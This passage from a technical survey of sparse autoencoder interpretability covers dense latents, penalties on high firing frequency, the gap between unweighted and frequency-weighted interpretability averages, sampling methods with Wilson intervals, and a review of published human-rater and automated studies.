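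The team then tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that the dense latents span. They set the component of every activation vector in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the result. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the comparison SAE, at widths of both 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents either, as their number levelled off early.

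Dense latents seem to depend on particular directions in the language model's activations, unlike Nanda's rare latents, which formed again around a new direction when he blocked the one they shared.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents are not random by-products of training, but it does not show that each one represents something. Under the √λ rule, removing the directions along which activations are large on most tokens would remove dense latents even if nobody could name what those directions represent. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that dense latents are often active together, so a mixture of the true directions can rebuild the activations just as well as the true directions can.

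### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, each with an automated test.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | a main topic of the current text | steering shifts the model's text to the right topic in over 75% of the cases where the topic changes |
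| Nullspace | for some, how uncertain the model's prediction is | over 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in directions with little direct effect on the next token |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
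| PCA | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Some of these latents are easy to interpret. Predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence a token is, which would explain why a language model tracks position on every token. The latents for paragraph position did not respond when the team inserted extra line breaks, which suggests they track real paragraphs and not just formatting.

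The alphabet latents show how arbitrary a frequency limit can be. Of the 114 latents in layer 25 that passed the alphabet test, only 21 were dense. One latent for tokens that start with M fires on 15% of tokens, while one for "br" fires on 0.6%. Both are easy to name from the tokens they promote, but an author who excludes dense latents would count only the one for "br".

Context-binding latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. An antipodal pair in layer 12 fired on facts about casinos and on a search for a buyer in one text, and on healthcare and on press conferences in another. The team had Gemma 2 2B continue texts while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, it found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to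 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may mark whichever topic is active, but the team could not rule out that they represent a general property too abstract to name.

In layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents. Most of their text examples show no clear pattern, and the tokens they promote are typically meaningless. When the team removed the direction of one pair from the activations, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they froze the step that rescales the activations before the model computes its output. The model therefore appears to use this direction to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, and their function remains unclear.

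The six classes cover less than half of all dense latents, but the share varies by layer. In layer 25, the alphabet and nullspace classes alone could cover up to 60% if they do not overlap. These shares are not comparable to a percentage of interpretable latents from a standard test. The PCA latents were classified by their geometry, although the team could not readily interpret them, and a rater shown text for a nullspace latent would probably give it a low score. The classification is also based on a single language model, with one dictionary width and one sparsity level for each layer.

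### Evidence that many are poor latents

Smith and colleagues write that high-frequency latents "often seem uninterpretable". In the JumpReLU SAEs they examined, automated interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity. This agrees with the protein-model study's results for its high-frequency band.

A direction can matter to the language model even if the SAE's latents represent it badly. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes one way this could happen. The paper uses artificial activations generated from 50 known features, with firing probabilities that fall steadily from 34.5% to 5%. About 40 of these features are dense by the usual cut-off, and all of them are real. On average, 11 features are active at once.

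An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. The SAE had only 5 latents to reconstruct about 11 active features, so combining features that tend to occur together in each latent reduced its error. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same L0, so training favoured the wrong latents. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many correct latents.

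Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. If the results on artificial data carry over to real language models, many published dense latents could be distorted versions of real, frequent features. That would fit both the experiment with the dense subspace and the low interpretability scores. But the evidence about frequent features comes from artificial data, so the link to dense latents in language models is only an inference.

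Raising L0 is not a safe remedy either, because it raises the limit L0/t on the number of dense latents. Gao and colleagues began to see many dense latents in GPT-2 small at about k = 256. The activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B have three times as many dimensions, so the same L0 may not have the same effect there.

### A penalty on high frequencies

Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty so that a dense latent costs more than many rare ones with the same total frequency. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In the notation used above, the new penalty can be written as

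λ[r₁(1 + r₁/r₀) + r₂(1 + r₂/r₀) + … + r_N(1 + r_N/r₀)]

The constant r₀ is the frequency at which the squared term equals the ordinary one. For latents that fire much less often than r₀, the penalty barely changes. The table shows three ways latents can contribute the same 0.5 to L0, with r₀ set at 10% for illustration.

| Latents | Ordinary penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent at 50% | 0.5λ | 3.0λ |
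| 10 latents at 5% | 0.5λ | 0.75λ |
| 500 latents at 0.1% | 0.5λ | 0.505λ |

A simpler penalty would use only the squared frequencies. The average squared frequency equals the square of the mean plus the variance. A given L0 fixes the mean, so this penalty would reduce the variance and push all latents towards the same frequency. The dictionary would lose its rare latents along with its dense ones, so a minimum firing frequency would exclude fewer latents. The team kept the ordinary term to avoid disturbing the low end of the frequency distribution.

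They tested the quadratic penalty on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It largely eliminated high-frequency latents and had no noticeable effect on the rest of the frequency histogram. At the same L0, reconstruction error was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but differences were clearer when latents were weighted by how often they fired.

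The team worried that the new penalty might split dense latents into rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The table shows that replacing one latent that fires on 50% of tokens with ten that each fire on 5% cuts the penalty by three quarters, even if the ten together fire on exactly the same tokens. The team did not test whether this splitting happens.

This splitting could lower a reported percentage. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 105 dense ones, none of them interpretable, and 80% of the others are interpretable. An author who excludes dense latents reports 80%. Then suppose each dense latent splits into ten that each fire on 5% of tokens, and these replace some of the ordinary latents because the width is fixed. The dictionary now has 1,050 uninterpretable latents that all fall below the density cut-off, so the author excludes nothing and reports 75%.

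Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether removing dense latents is desirable, since some may represent something nobody yet understands. A reader of their post argued that dense latents could be the axes of a space that the language model uses constantly. Breaking such axes into latents that fire less often might raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a less accurate description of the model. Sun and colleagues also regard their results as a challenge to penalties designed to remove dense latents.

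### Why the usual tests suit them badly

Many automated tests ask a judge to tell text on which a latent fires from text on which it does not. For a dense latent, text on which it does not fire is scarce. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens does not fire at all in only 3.4% of random 32-token passages. For a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, the figure is about 0.001%. Real firings often come in runs, so passages without any are more common than this, but they may still be hard to find.

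The same latent can fail the test, pass it or drop out of the count, depending on how the procedure handles random passages. If the procedure labels them as silent without checking, it marks the judge wrong for correctly saying that the latent fires there. If it checks them and finds firings in nearly all of them, a judge can get nearly perfect accuracy by answering "yes" every time. If it requires silent passages, it may not find enough of them, and the latent then gets no score.

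Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a latent fires, which may carry most of the information for a position latent. Sun and colleagues found these latents by correlating position with the activation vector's component along the latent's direction, not with whether the latent fired. Smith and colleagues' test is better suited to such latents because the judge estimates the strength of the highest activation in each passage.

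The explanation of a latent also depends on which examples are chosen. Sun and colleagues had a language model explain one context-binding latent from five examples at a time. The explanations were often specific when all five examples came from the same text (mentions of a particular band and its music, for instance) but vague when they came from different texts (lists of related items). Drawing each example from a different document protects against copied text, but it hides whatever a context-binding latent tracks within a single document.

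Alphabet latents are also hard to interpret from the text on which they fire, because they concern the next token. A rater who sees only that text for the M latent may find no pattern, but the pattern is obvious from a list of the tokens the latent promotes. Bricken and colleagues' rubric includes such a list, but many automated tests use only the text on which a latent fires. A low score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dense latent represents nothing.

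### What excluding them does to the percentage

Dense latents make up 0.6% of the layer 25 dictionary. Suppose they are excluded and 80% of the remaining latents are interpretable. As an estimate for the whole dictionary, 80% is about 0.5 percentage points too high if none of the dense latents are interpretable, and about 0.1 points too low if all of them are. Either error is much smaller than the sampling error in most studies.

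An author who does not exclude dense latents may still never rate one. A random sample of 200 latents from this dictionary would contain 1.3 dense latents on average and would have a 28% chance of containing none. This may help explain why human raters found the latents of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable, although researchers had seen the cluster of very frequent latents only in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues reproduce the raters' result from earlier work on JumpReLU.

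The effect can be much larger in a narrow dictionary with a high L0. One of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had 2,048 latents and k = 256, so the average latent fired on 12.5% of tokens, which is above the usual cut-off. Excluding dense latents from this SAE could remove a large part of its dictionary.

A user of the SAE also encounters dense latents more often than their small share in layer 25 suggests. If 105 latents each fire on more than 10% of tokens, a token activates more than ten of them on average.

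## Counting latents equally or by how often they fire

In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a hundred dense latents can account for almost a third of those that a typical token activates. They hardly affect the reported fraction if every latent counts equally, but they can lower it by more than 20 percentage points if latents count in proportion to how often they fire.

### Two averages

Let sᵢ be the score of latent i. It can be a number such as a correlation, or simply 1 for a latent above the cut-off and 0 for any other. The usual figure is the unweighted mean:

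U = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The frequency-weighted mean multiplies each score by the latent's firing frequency:

V = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + r_N s_N) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

The denominator of V is L0. If scores are either 0 or 1, U is the chance that a latent picked at random from the list is interpretable, and V is the chance that a firing picked at random from ordinary text comes from an interpretable latent. U is useful to a researcher browsing a dictionary, and V to someone who runs a sentence through the SAE and looks at the active latents. Smith and colleagues did this on Neuronpedia, a website for looking up latents, and found that the active latents did not seem to match crisp explanations perfectly.

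Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100. Suppose also that 100 of the latents are uninterpretable and each fire on 30% of tokens, and that 80% of the others are interpretable, regardless of how often they fire.

| Latents | Number | Active on the average token | Of these, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| All others | 130,972 | 70 | 56 |
| Whole dictionary | 131,072 | 100 | 56 |

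The unweighted fraction is 0.8 × 130,972 / 131,072, or 79.9%. The weighted fraction is 56/100, or 56%. If every latent outside the dense group were interpretable, the unweighted fraction would rise to 99.9%, but the weighted fraction could not exceed 70%.

The gap between the two averages depends on how scores vary with frequency:

V − U = Cov(r, s) / (L0/N)

Cov(r, s) is the covariance of frequency and score across the dictionary, and L0/N is the average frequency. If frequent latents score lower, V is below U. Even a weak correlation can produce a large gap between U and V. In the example, if all the latents outside the dense group fire equally often, the correlation between frequency and interpretability is only −0.06. The gap is still 24 points because each dense latent fires almost 400 times as often as the average latent.

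Weighting the scores of an ordinary random sample may not reveal this gap. A sample of 200 latents from this dictionary has an 86% chance of containing none of the dense ones, and the weighted mean of such a sample would again be about 80%. To estimate V, an author has to make sure some dense latents are rated.

### Which exclusions matter under each average

The earlier bounds for the whole-dictionary fraction also hold for V if e is the excluded share of firings instead of the excluded share of latents. The next table uses the same width of 131,072 and L0 of 100, assuming that a tenth of the latents are dead and another tenth each fire on fewer than one token in a million.

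| Excluded group | Share of latents | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 10% | 0% |
| Below one token in a million | 10% | under 0.02% |
| 100 latents at 30% of tokens | 0.08% | 30% |

Leaving out the dead and rare latents hardly changes V but can shift U by up to 20 points. Leaving out the dense latents hardly changes U but has a large effect on V. An author who reports a weighted fraction therefore needs to say much less about the frequency floor and much more about any upper limit on frequency.

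V is also less sensitive to how finely a dictionary divides a subject. If a latent that fires on 0.3% of tokens splits into three that each fire on a different third of those tokens, the three together have the same weight in V as the original, but count three times as much in the unweighted mean, U. Splitting a dense latent into ten equally uninterpretable ones lowers U but leaves V unchanged.

### DeepMind's weighted scores

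Smith and colleagues argued in research notes from March 2025 for weighting latents by how often they fire. Removing an uninterpretable latent that fires constantly is a bigger improvement than removing one that rarely fires, but each counts equally in an unweighted mean.

They illustrate the problem with an extreme case, an SAE in which nearly every latent detects one specific pair of neighbouring words. The few remaining latents, as many as the activation vector has entries, reconstruct the rest of the vector. The word-pair latents are trivial to explain, so the SAE would score very well on the unweighted mean and poorly on the weighted one.

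U and V could differ by about 98 percentage points. Gemma 2 2B has activation vectors with 2,304 entries, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents would contain 128,768 word-pair latents. If these are all interpretable and the other 2,304 are not, U is 98%. If each of the other 2,304 fires on half of all tokens, together they add 1,152 to L0. At most one word-pair latent fires at a time, because a token completes only one pair with the token before it, so V is below 0.1%. A reader would notice from the L0 of about 1,150 that something was wrong with this SAE, but the dictionary in the first example has an ordinary L0 of 100, so a reader would not notice the gap between 80% and 56% from its L0.

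Smith and colleagues calculated both averages, one counting latents equally and one weighting them by how often they fire, when they tested their penalty on latents that fire frequently. They compared JumpReLU SAEs with and without the penalty, TopK SAEs, and Gated SAEs, all on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between its true activation levels and a judge's estimates of them, so the results are average scores, not shares of latents above a cut-off.

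The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, although TopK and Gated SAEs were slightly ahead at a given sparsity. With weighting, nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 increased. JumpReLU SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, and Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Beyond a certain L0, the weighted scores of the JumpReLU SAEs with the new penalty rose again, which the team could not explain.

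Weighting made a difference because frequent latents had lower scores. This may also explain part of the drop at higher L0, since the average latent in a dictionary of fixed width fires more often when L0 is higher. Smith and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards sparsity makes latents more likely to have a single meaning. In a different test, Gao and colleagues similarly found that explanations based on token patterns got worse as L0 rose. But a higher L0 improved their SAEs on two other tests, which measured how well latents capture known concepts and whether removing a latent affects only a few of the model's outputs. A lower weighted score at high L0 therefore doesn't mean the SAE is worse in every respect.

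Smith and colleagues note in a footnote that their earlier work sampled latents uniformly, after excluding those that fired too rarely to provide enough data. This procedure almost never selects a dense latent. It may explain why automated scores, like human ratings, showed little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs in the earlier comparison that Lieberum and colleagues summarise.

### Later work

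Smith and colleagues recommended plotting weighted scores alongside unweighted ones. Later that year, some of the same researchers released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and plotted automated scores against firing frequency for the 1-billion-parameter model. Frequent latents were slightly less interpretable, as the earlier notes had found. They also report that a higher L0 had no significant effect on interpretability, unlike the weighted results from March. They do not mention weighting the scores, so the two findings may differ because they average the latents differently. The SAEs also differ, because a strong penalty on high frequencies had removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

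Even with these latents removed, U and V could still differ. Some of the new SAEs have about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 100. In such an SAE, 1,000 latents that each fire on just under 10% of tokens could produce nearly all the firings, although they make up only 0.4% of the latents.

Other recent papers still give every latent the same chance of being scored, as van der Ben and colleagues did. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges latents in a hierarchy, scores 200 random latents per SAE. In one of its two-level SAEs, with about 49,000 latents, 55 of the 64 latents active on an average token belong to the first level. Weighting latents by how often they fire would give that level 86% of the total weight, whereas random sampling weights it only by its share of the latents.

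### What frequency weighting hides

Rare latents barely affect the weighted mean. A thousand latents that each fire on one token in a million together add 0.001 to L0. If L0 is 100, they have 0.001% of the weight, so V would be almost the same whether all or none of them were interpretable.

This is a serious drawback for safety work. A latent that responds only to requests for help with a particular crime may fire very rarely on ordinary text, yet it could be the one an investigator most needs to understand. If most such latents were uninterpretable, V would not show it. U would reflect them in proportion to their number, unless the frequency floor removed them.

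The weights also depend on the text used to measure firing frequencies. Suppose that 80% of the latents active on prose are interpretable but only 60% of those active on code, and that L0 is the same for both. With the same latents and ratings, V is 79% on a corpus with 5% code and 70% on a corpus with 50% code. The corpus also affects which latents drop out and which examples the judge sees, and these can change both U and V. But V can change through its weights even if the counted set and all the scores stay fixed.

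Smith and colleagues had this problem when they adapted existing SAEs to chat data. Their weighted scores gave more weight to latents that fire often in chats, and they found the results hard to interpret because they depended so much on the dataset. In some runs, they reset a share of the latents before the extra training so that these could learn patterns specific to chats. This could lower the weighted score below that of the original SAEs, but the adapted SAEs were still better at detecting harmful requests. The team suggests this may be because the new chat latents had received less training than the latents they replaced, while the old latents had added to the interpretability score without being useful for the task.

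### Weak and strong firings

V gives a latent that is barely active on a token as much weight as one at its maximum. The scores behind V often come largely from strong activations, as in SAEBench. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested latents separately at different activation strengths, using an odd-one-out task like the one in the protein-model study, and found that accuracy depended on the strength. Accuracy for the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even when the examples came from the weaker part of their range, compared with 20% for guessing. A score based on strong activations therefore seems a fair guide to weak ones for the most interpretable latents, but not necessarily for the rest.

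A weighted fraction of 56% means that 56% of firings belong to latents judged interpretable, but not all of those firings necessarily fit their latent's explanation. Only 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic script latent in A/1 are Arabic text. If this were typical of interpretable latents, 45% of all firings in the example would fit their latent's explanation.

One alternative is to weight each latent by its average activation, which discounts faint firings. Another is to weight it by its average squared activation, which measures the size of its contribution to the rebuilt vector because each direction dᵢ has length one. SAEBench uses activation strength only to choose examples for a given latent, not to weight latents against each other. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) adopts the SAEBench score and defines it as the share of test passages that the judge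 classifies correctly, so the formula includes neither strength nor frequency.

### Comparing dictionaries with different frequencies

Two SAEs can have the same L0 and very different frequency distributions. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three types of SAE at an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in g-SAEs, which use gradients in training, on 0.43% in TopK SAEs, and on 1.10% in end-to-end SAEs. The g-SAEs had fewer latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens than the other two types, but more that fired on over 10%. If interpretability varies with frequency, such SAEs could have different average scores only because their latents fire at different frequencies.

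Using the same group shares for both dictionaries in the formula over frequency groups removes this effect from the comparison. Demographers do the same when they compare countries' death rates by applying each country's age-specific rates to one standard population. In the example below, each group's common share is the average of its shares in the two dictionaries.

| Firing frequency | Share of narrow dictionary | Share of wide dictionary | Common share | Interpretable, narrow | Interpretable, wide |
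|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 80% | 55% | 90% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 15% | 32.5% | 70% | 65% |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 30% | 25% |

With their own shares, the narrow dictionary has an interpretable fraction of 68% and the wide one 79%. With the common shares, the fractions are 76% and 71%. The narrow dictionary has a higher fraction in every group. The wide one is higher with their own shares only because most of its latents are in the group that is easiest to interpret.

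The narrow dictionary would come out ahead here under any set of common shares. The choice of shares matters when each dictionary is better in some groups. Suppose that 95% of the wide dictionary's rarest latents are interpretable instead of 85%. With the common shares from the table, the wide dictionary would be ahead by half a point. If the shares instead reflect firings, with 90% for the most frequent group, 9% for the middle one and 1% for the rarest, it would be about five points behind. Publishing the interpretable fraction for each group lets readers apply the shares that suit their purpose.

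Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a version of this method in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They measured each latent's sensitivity on new texts that a language model wrote to resemble the latent's examples. In 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at about 1 million. Wider SAEs may simply contain more rare latents, so they reweighted the latents to give every SAE the same frequency distribution, an average over all widths. The decline remained, which is good evidence that the mix of frequencies did not cause it.

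Reweighting could not include latents that the team had already excluded. The team left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, as well as latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The second filter removed 51% of the remaining latents in the narrowest SAEs and 79% in the widest. The team lists as limitations that it missed rare latents and made little use of activation strength.

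Common shares are unsuitable if a researcher also wants to judge the mix of frequencies. A penalty that removes uninterpretable dense latents raises V, because fewer firings then come from latents that nobody understands. A comparison with common shares holds the mix fixed, so it does not reflect that gain. Such a comparison may also be impossible, since the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs have no latents above 10% and so no interpretable fraction for that group.

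Matching on frequency can also hide a real difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* first compared the protein model's most stable latents with its least stable ones, matched on firing frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had placed both sets in the high-frequency band, where almost no latents were clearly interpretable, so neither set could do better than the other. The researchers then divided the latents by frequency and examined the lower band, where a separate measure suggested that the advantage of stable latents was concentrated.

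## How latents are chosen for rating, and how many

Researchers usually calculate the reported fraction by rating a few dozen to a thousand latents out of tens of thousands. How they choose those latents determines which others the fraction applies to, and how many they rate determines how precise it is.

### Ways of choosing latents

A uniform random draw gives every latent in the counted set the same chance of selection, so the interpretable share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in that set. Most large automated studies sample this way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) drew 200 latents from each SAE after excluding those that fire on fewer than one token in a million. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) drew 100 from each SAE.

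Each layer of a language model usually gets its own SAE, so a study of a whole model has to divide its ratings among the layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) rated 30 random live latents from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The average across layers was 80%, which is a more precise estimate than the figure for any single layer. This average counts all layers equally, although two of the 12 SAEs are twice as wide as the others. Weighting the layers by width would give 79%, but the difference could be larger if the widths varied more.

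A sample from one frequency band can't show how many latents outside that band are interpretable. An author can sample several bands, but must weight each band's result by its share of the dictionary. In the earlier example of 100,000 latents, 5% are dead, 10% very rare, 25% fairly rare and 60% more frequent. Suppose an author rates 200 latents from each of the three live bands and finds 5%, 50% and 85% of them interpretable. The weighted fraction for the whole dictionary is then 64%, with a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. Averaging the 600 ratings without weights would give 47%, because very rare latents make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the dictionary.

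Some authors take latents in list order, for example the first 50. This is usually as good as a random draw because the numbering is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* points out that shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its function unchanged. List order is not a good substitute for a random draw when the list has been sorted by score or frequency, or when the order matters to the SAE's design, as in Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the input on their own. The author also has to fix the number of latents in advance, since stopping after a run of good ones would raise the percentage.

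Choosing latents for their relevance to a task can substantially change the result. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of latents from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8. Latents from circuits, which are small sets of latents that together account for one behaviour of the model, averaged 62.3 for grammatical agreement and 81.5 for a task based on short biographies. The latents in the biography circuit are the relevant ones for understanding how the model handles that task, but their average overstates the interpretability of the whole dictionary by about 29 points.

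Researchers also rate small samples to check an automated judge against people, not to estimate the interpretable fraction. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 latents chosen to cover different layers and low, middle and high automated scores. One researcher's pass-or-fail decisions matched the automated ones for 38 latents, and the other's for 37. This is good evidence for the automated score on this kind of mix, but the number of latents that passed depends on how many high-scoring ones were included. In *C2R* (2026), three people repeated the judge's task on 30 latents from one layer and agreed with 97.3% of its predictions, which also measures the judge's reliability rather than how much of the dictionary is interpretable.

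### How precise a sample is

If s of n randomly drawn latents are interpretable, the sample fraction is p = s/n. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true fraction in the counted set:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In Nanda's 2023 replication, 6 of 8 latents seemed interpretable, so p is 0.75. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson formula gives 0.669 ± 0.260, or 41% to 93%. The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 45% to an impossible 105%, which is why the Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples.

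| Interpretable latents | Sample fraction | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 41% to 93% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

Kissane and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method, which is more cautious and gives 61% to 92% for 24 of 30.

For a margin of m on either side, an author needs roughly this many latents:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/m²

If 80% of latents are interpretable, estimating that fraction to within five points takes a random sample of about 250 latents, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 1,000. The dictionary's width hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 1,000 random latents give about the same precision for a dictionary of 34 million latents as for one of 131,072.

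The interval accounts only for randomness in which latents were sampled, not for latents excluded from sampling. Suppose half of a dictionary is dead or too rare to score, and 800 of 1,000 latents sampled from the other half are interpretable. The interval of 77% to 82% applies only to that second half. The fraction for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 39% to 91%. The interval also leaves out errors in the scores, such as noise from the random choice of examples.

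### Published figures

The table lists studies by date. The three results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they describe older SAEs. All three come from small panels of human raters.

| Study | Year | Latents rated | Selection and exclusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | 2024 | 30 per SAE | random within each layer, without latents silent on 100,000 inputs | 60% to 97% by layer for GPT-2 small, 80% on average |
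| Gated SAE study | 2024 | 342 in total | random, 5 or 8 per SAE | Gated and ordinary SAEs similar |
| JumpReLU study | 2024 | 405 in total | 5 from each of 81 SAEs | three SAE types similar |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* | 2025 | two SAEs of 32,768 latents | all latents | average score 0.72 |
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | 2025 | 56 | about 14 from each of four layers | a third above 80% accuracy, one in seven below 30% |
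| Heap and colleagues | 2025 | 100 per SAE | random | trained and randomised models often similar |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 2026 | 200 per SAE | random, without latents below one token in a million | average accuracy 0.90 for an ordinary SAE |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 1,000 per SAE | random from the whole dictionary | 17% and 35% stand for a high-level concept |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 2026 | 141 | one frequency band, after screening | 12% or 43%, depending on the criterion |

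Few of these results are percentages of interpretable latents, and those that are use different tests, so the results in the last column can't be ranked. The 56 latents from 2025 show how much the cut-off alone can change the percentage. In that study, the researchers played the odd-one-out game themselves and picked the right text 65% of the time on average. About 34% of the latents would count as interpretable with a cut-off at 80% accuracy, but about 86% would with a cut-off at 30%. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, and with 56 latents the 34% figure has an interval of 23% to 47%.

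### The human-rater studies

In A/1, one person rated intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The 2024 studies used more raters and more SAEs, but still rated few latents from each SAE.

Kissane and colleagues studied the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens in a language model. For each latent, two of the researchers together examined the 20 texts on which it fired most strongly, random texts on which it fired less strongly, and the tokens it promoted. Their standard was fairly strict, since they wanted a clear pattern in all 20 texts and in the random ones. They warn that they may have been overconfident about some latents and missed abstract patterns in others.

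The results differ a lot between layers. In the first five layers of GPT-2 small, 91% of the rated latents were interpretable, compared with 72% in the other seven. The highest fraction was 97%, in three of the early layers, and the lowest was 60%, in layer 8 (counting from 0). Some of this variation is noise, since only 30 latents were rated per layer, but if all 12 layers had the same true fraction, a spread this wide would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 studies. A percentage from one layer is therefore a poor guide to the others, however many latents it is based on.

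The reported fraction also depends on the exclusion of dead latents, because the denominator contains only latents that fired at least once in 100,000 inputs. The excluded share can be roughly estimated for one of the SAEs, which was trained on a two-layer model. Kissane and colleagues found 586 latents that predict a particular token because it followed the same context earlier in the text, and they put this family at 5% of the live latents. That implies that about 11,700 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents, or 72%, are live. They rated 83% of the live latents in their sample as interpretable, so about 60% of the whole dictionary would be interpretable if none of the excluded latents are.

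*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones. Five raters judged 150 random latents from SAEs on the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from SAEs on Gemma-7B. For each latent, the rater answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. The raters did not know which SAE a latent came from, although because of a technical problem they rated the attention SAEs for Gemma-7B separately.

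The study was designed to compare Gated latents with ordinary ones. Each rater saw equal numbers of both from every combination of layer and site, so a strict rater lowered both sides equally. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 up one step. The interval for this difference is 0 to 0.26, labeled as 90% in the text but 95% in a figure caption. The 90% label is more likely to be correct, because a one-sided test gave p = 0.06, and a 95% interval that just touches zero would correspond to a p-value near 0.025.

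The same data cannot give a useful percentage for any single SAE, because each contributed only five or eight latents. If four of five are interpretable, the Wilson interval is 38% to 96%. The raters also seem to have differed in strictness, which the authors take as a sign that the labels are still quite subjective. Different raters might have produced a different percentage from the same latents.

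Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used nearly the same design for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They chose 81 SAEs, covering three layers, three sites per layer, the three SAE types, and average numbers of active latents near 20, 75 and 150. Each of five raters judged one latent from every SAE, for a total of 405 ratings, or 135 per type. The three types had similar distributions of "yes", "maybe" and "no" ratings.

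How similar they really are is less certain. For two samples of n latents each, the margin on the difference between their interpretable fractions is about

1.96√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 135 latents per type and interpretable fractions near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two types is almost ten points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of five. The sample was also unlikely to include a dense latent. Fewer than 0.06% of latents in these SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens, so 405 random draws would include about 0.2 of them on average.

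The same team also automatically scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. With samples this large, sampling error matters little for the average score. The test itself is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the judge predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanation. A good score could partly reflect an explanation that fits those texts but fails on others.

### The Boltz-1 study

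Boltz-1, the protein model from earlier sections, processes chains of amino acids. Each position in a chain is called a residue and corresponds to a token in text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* examined a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents on one of the model's 48 layers. The paper is an unusually clear example of how the interpretable percentage depends on each step of the selection.

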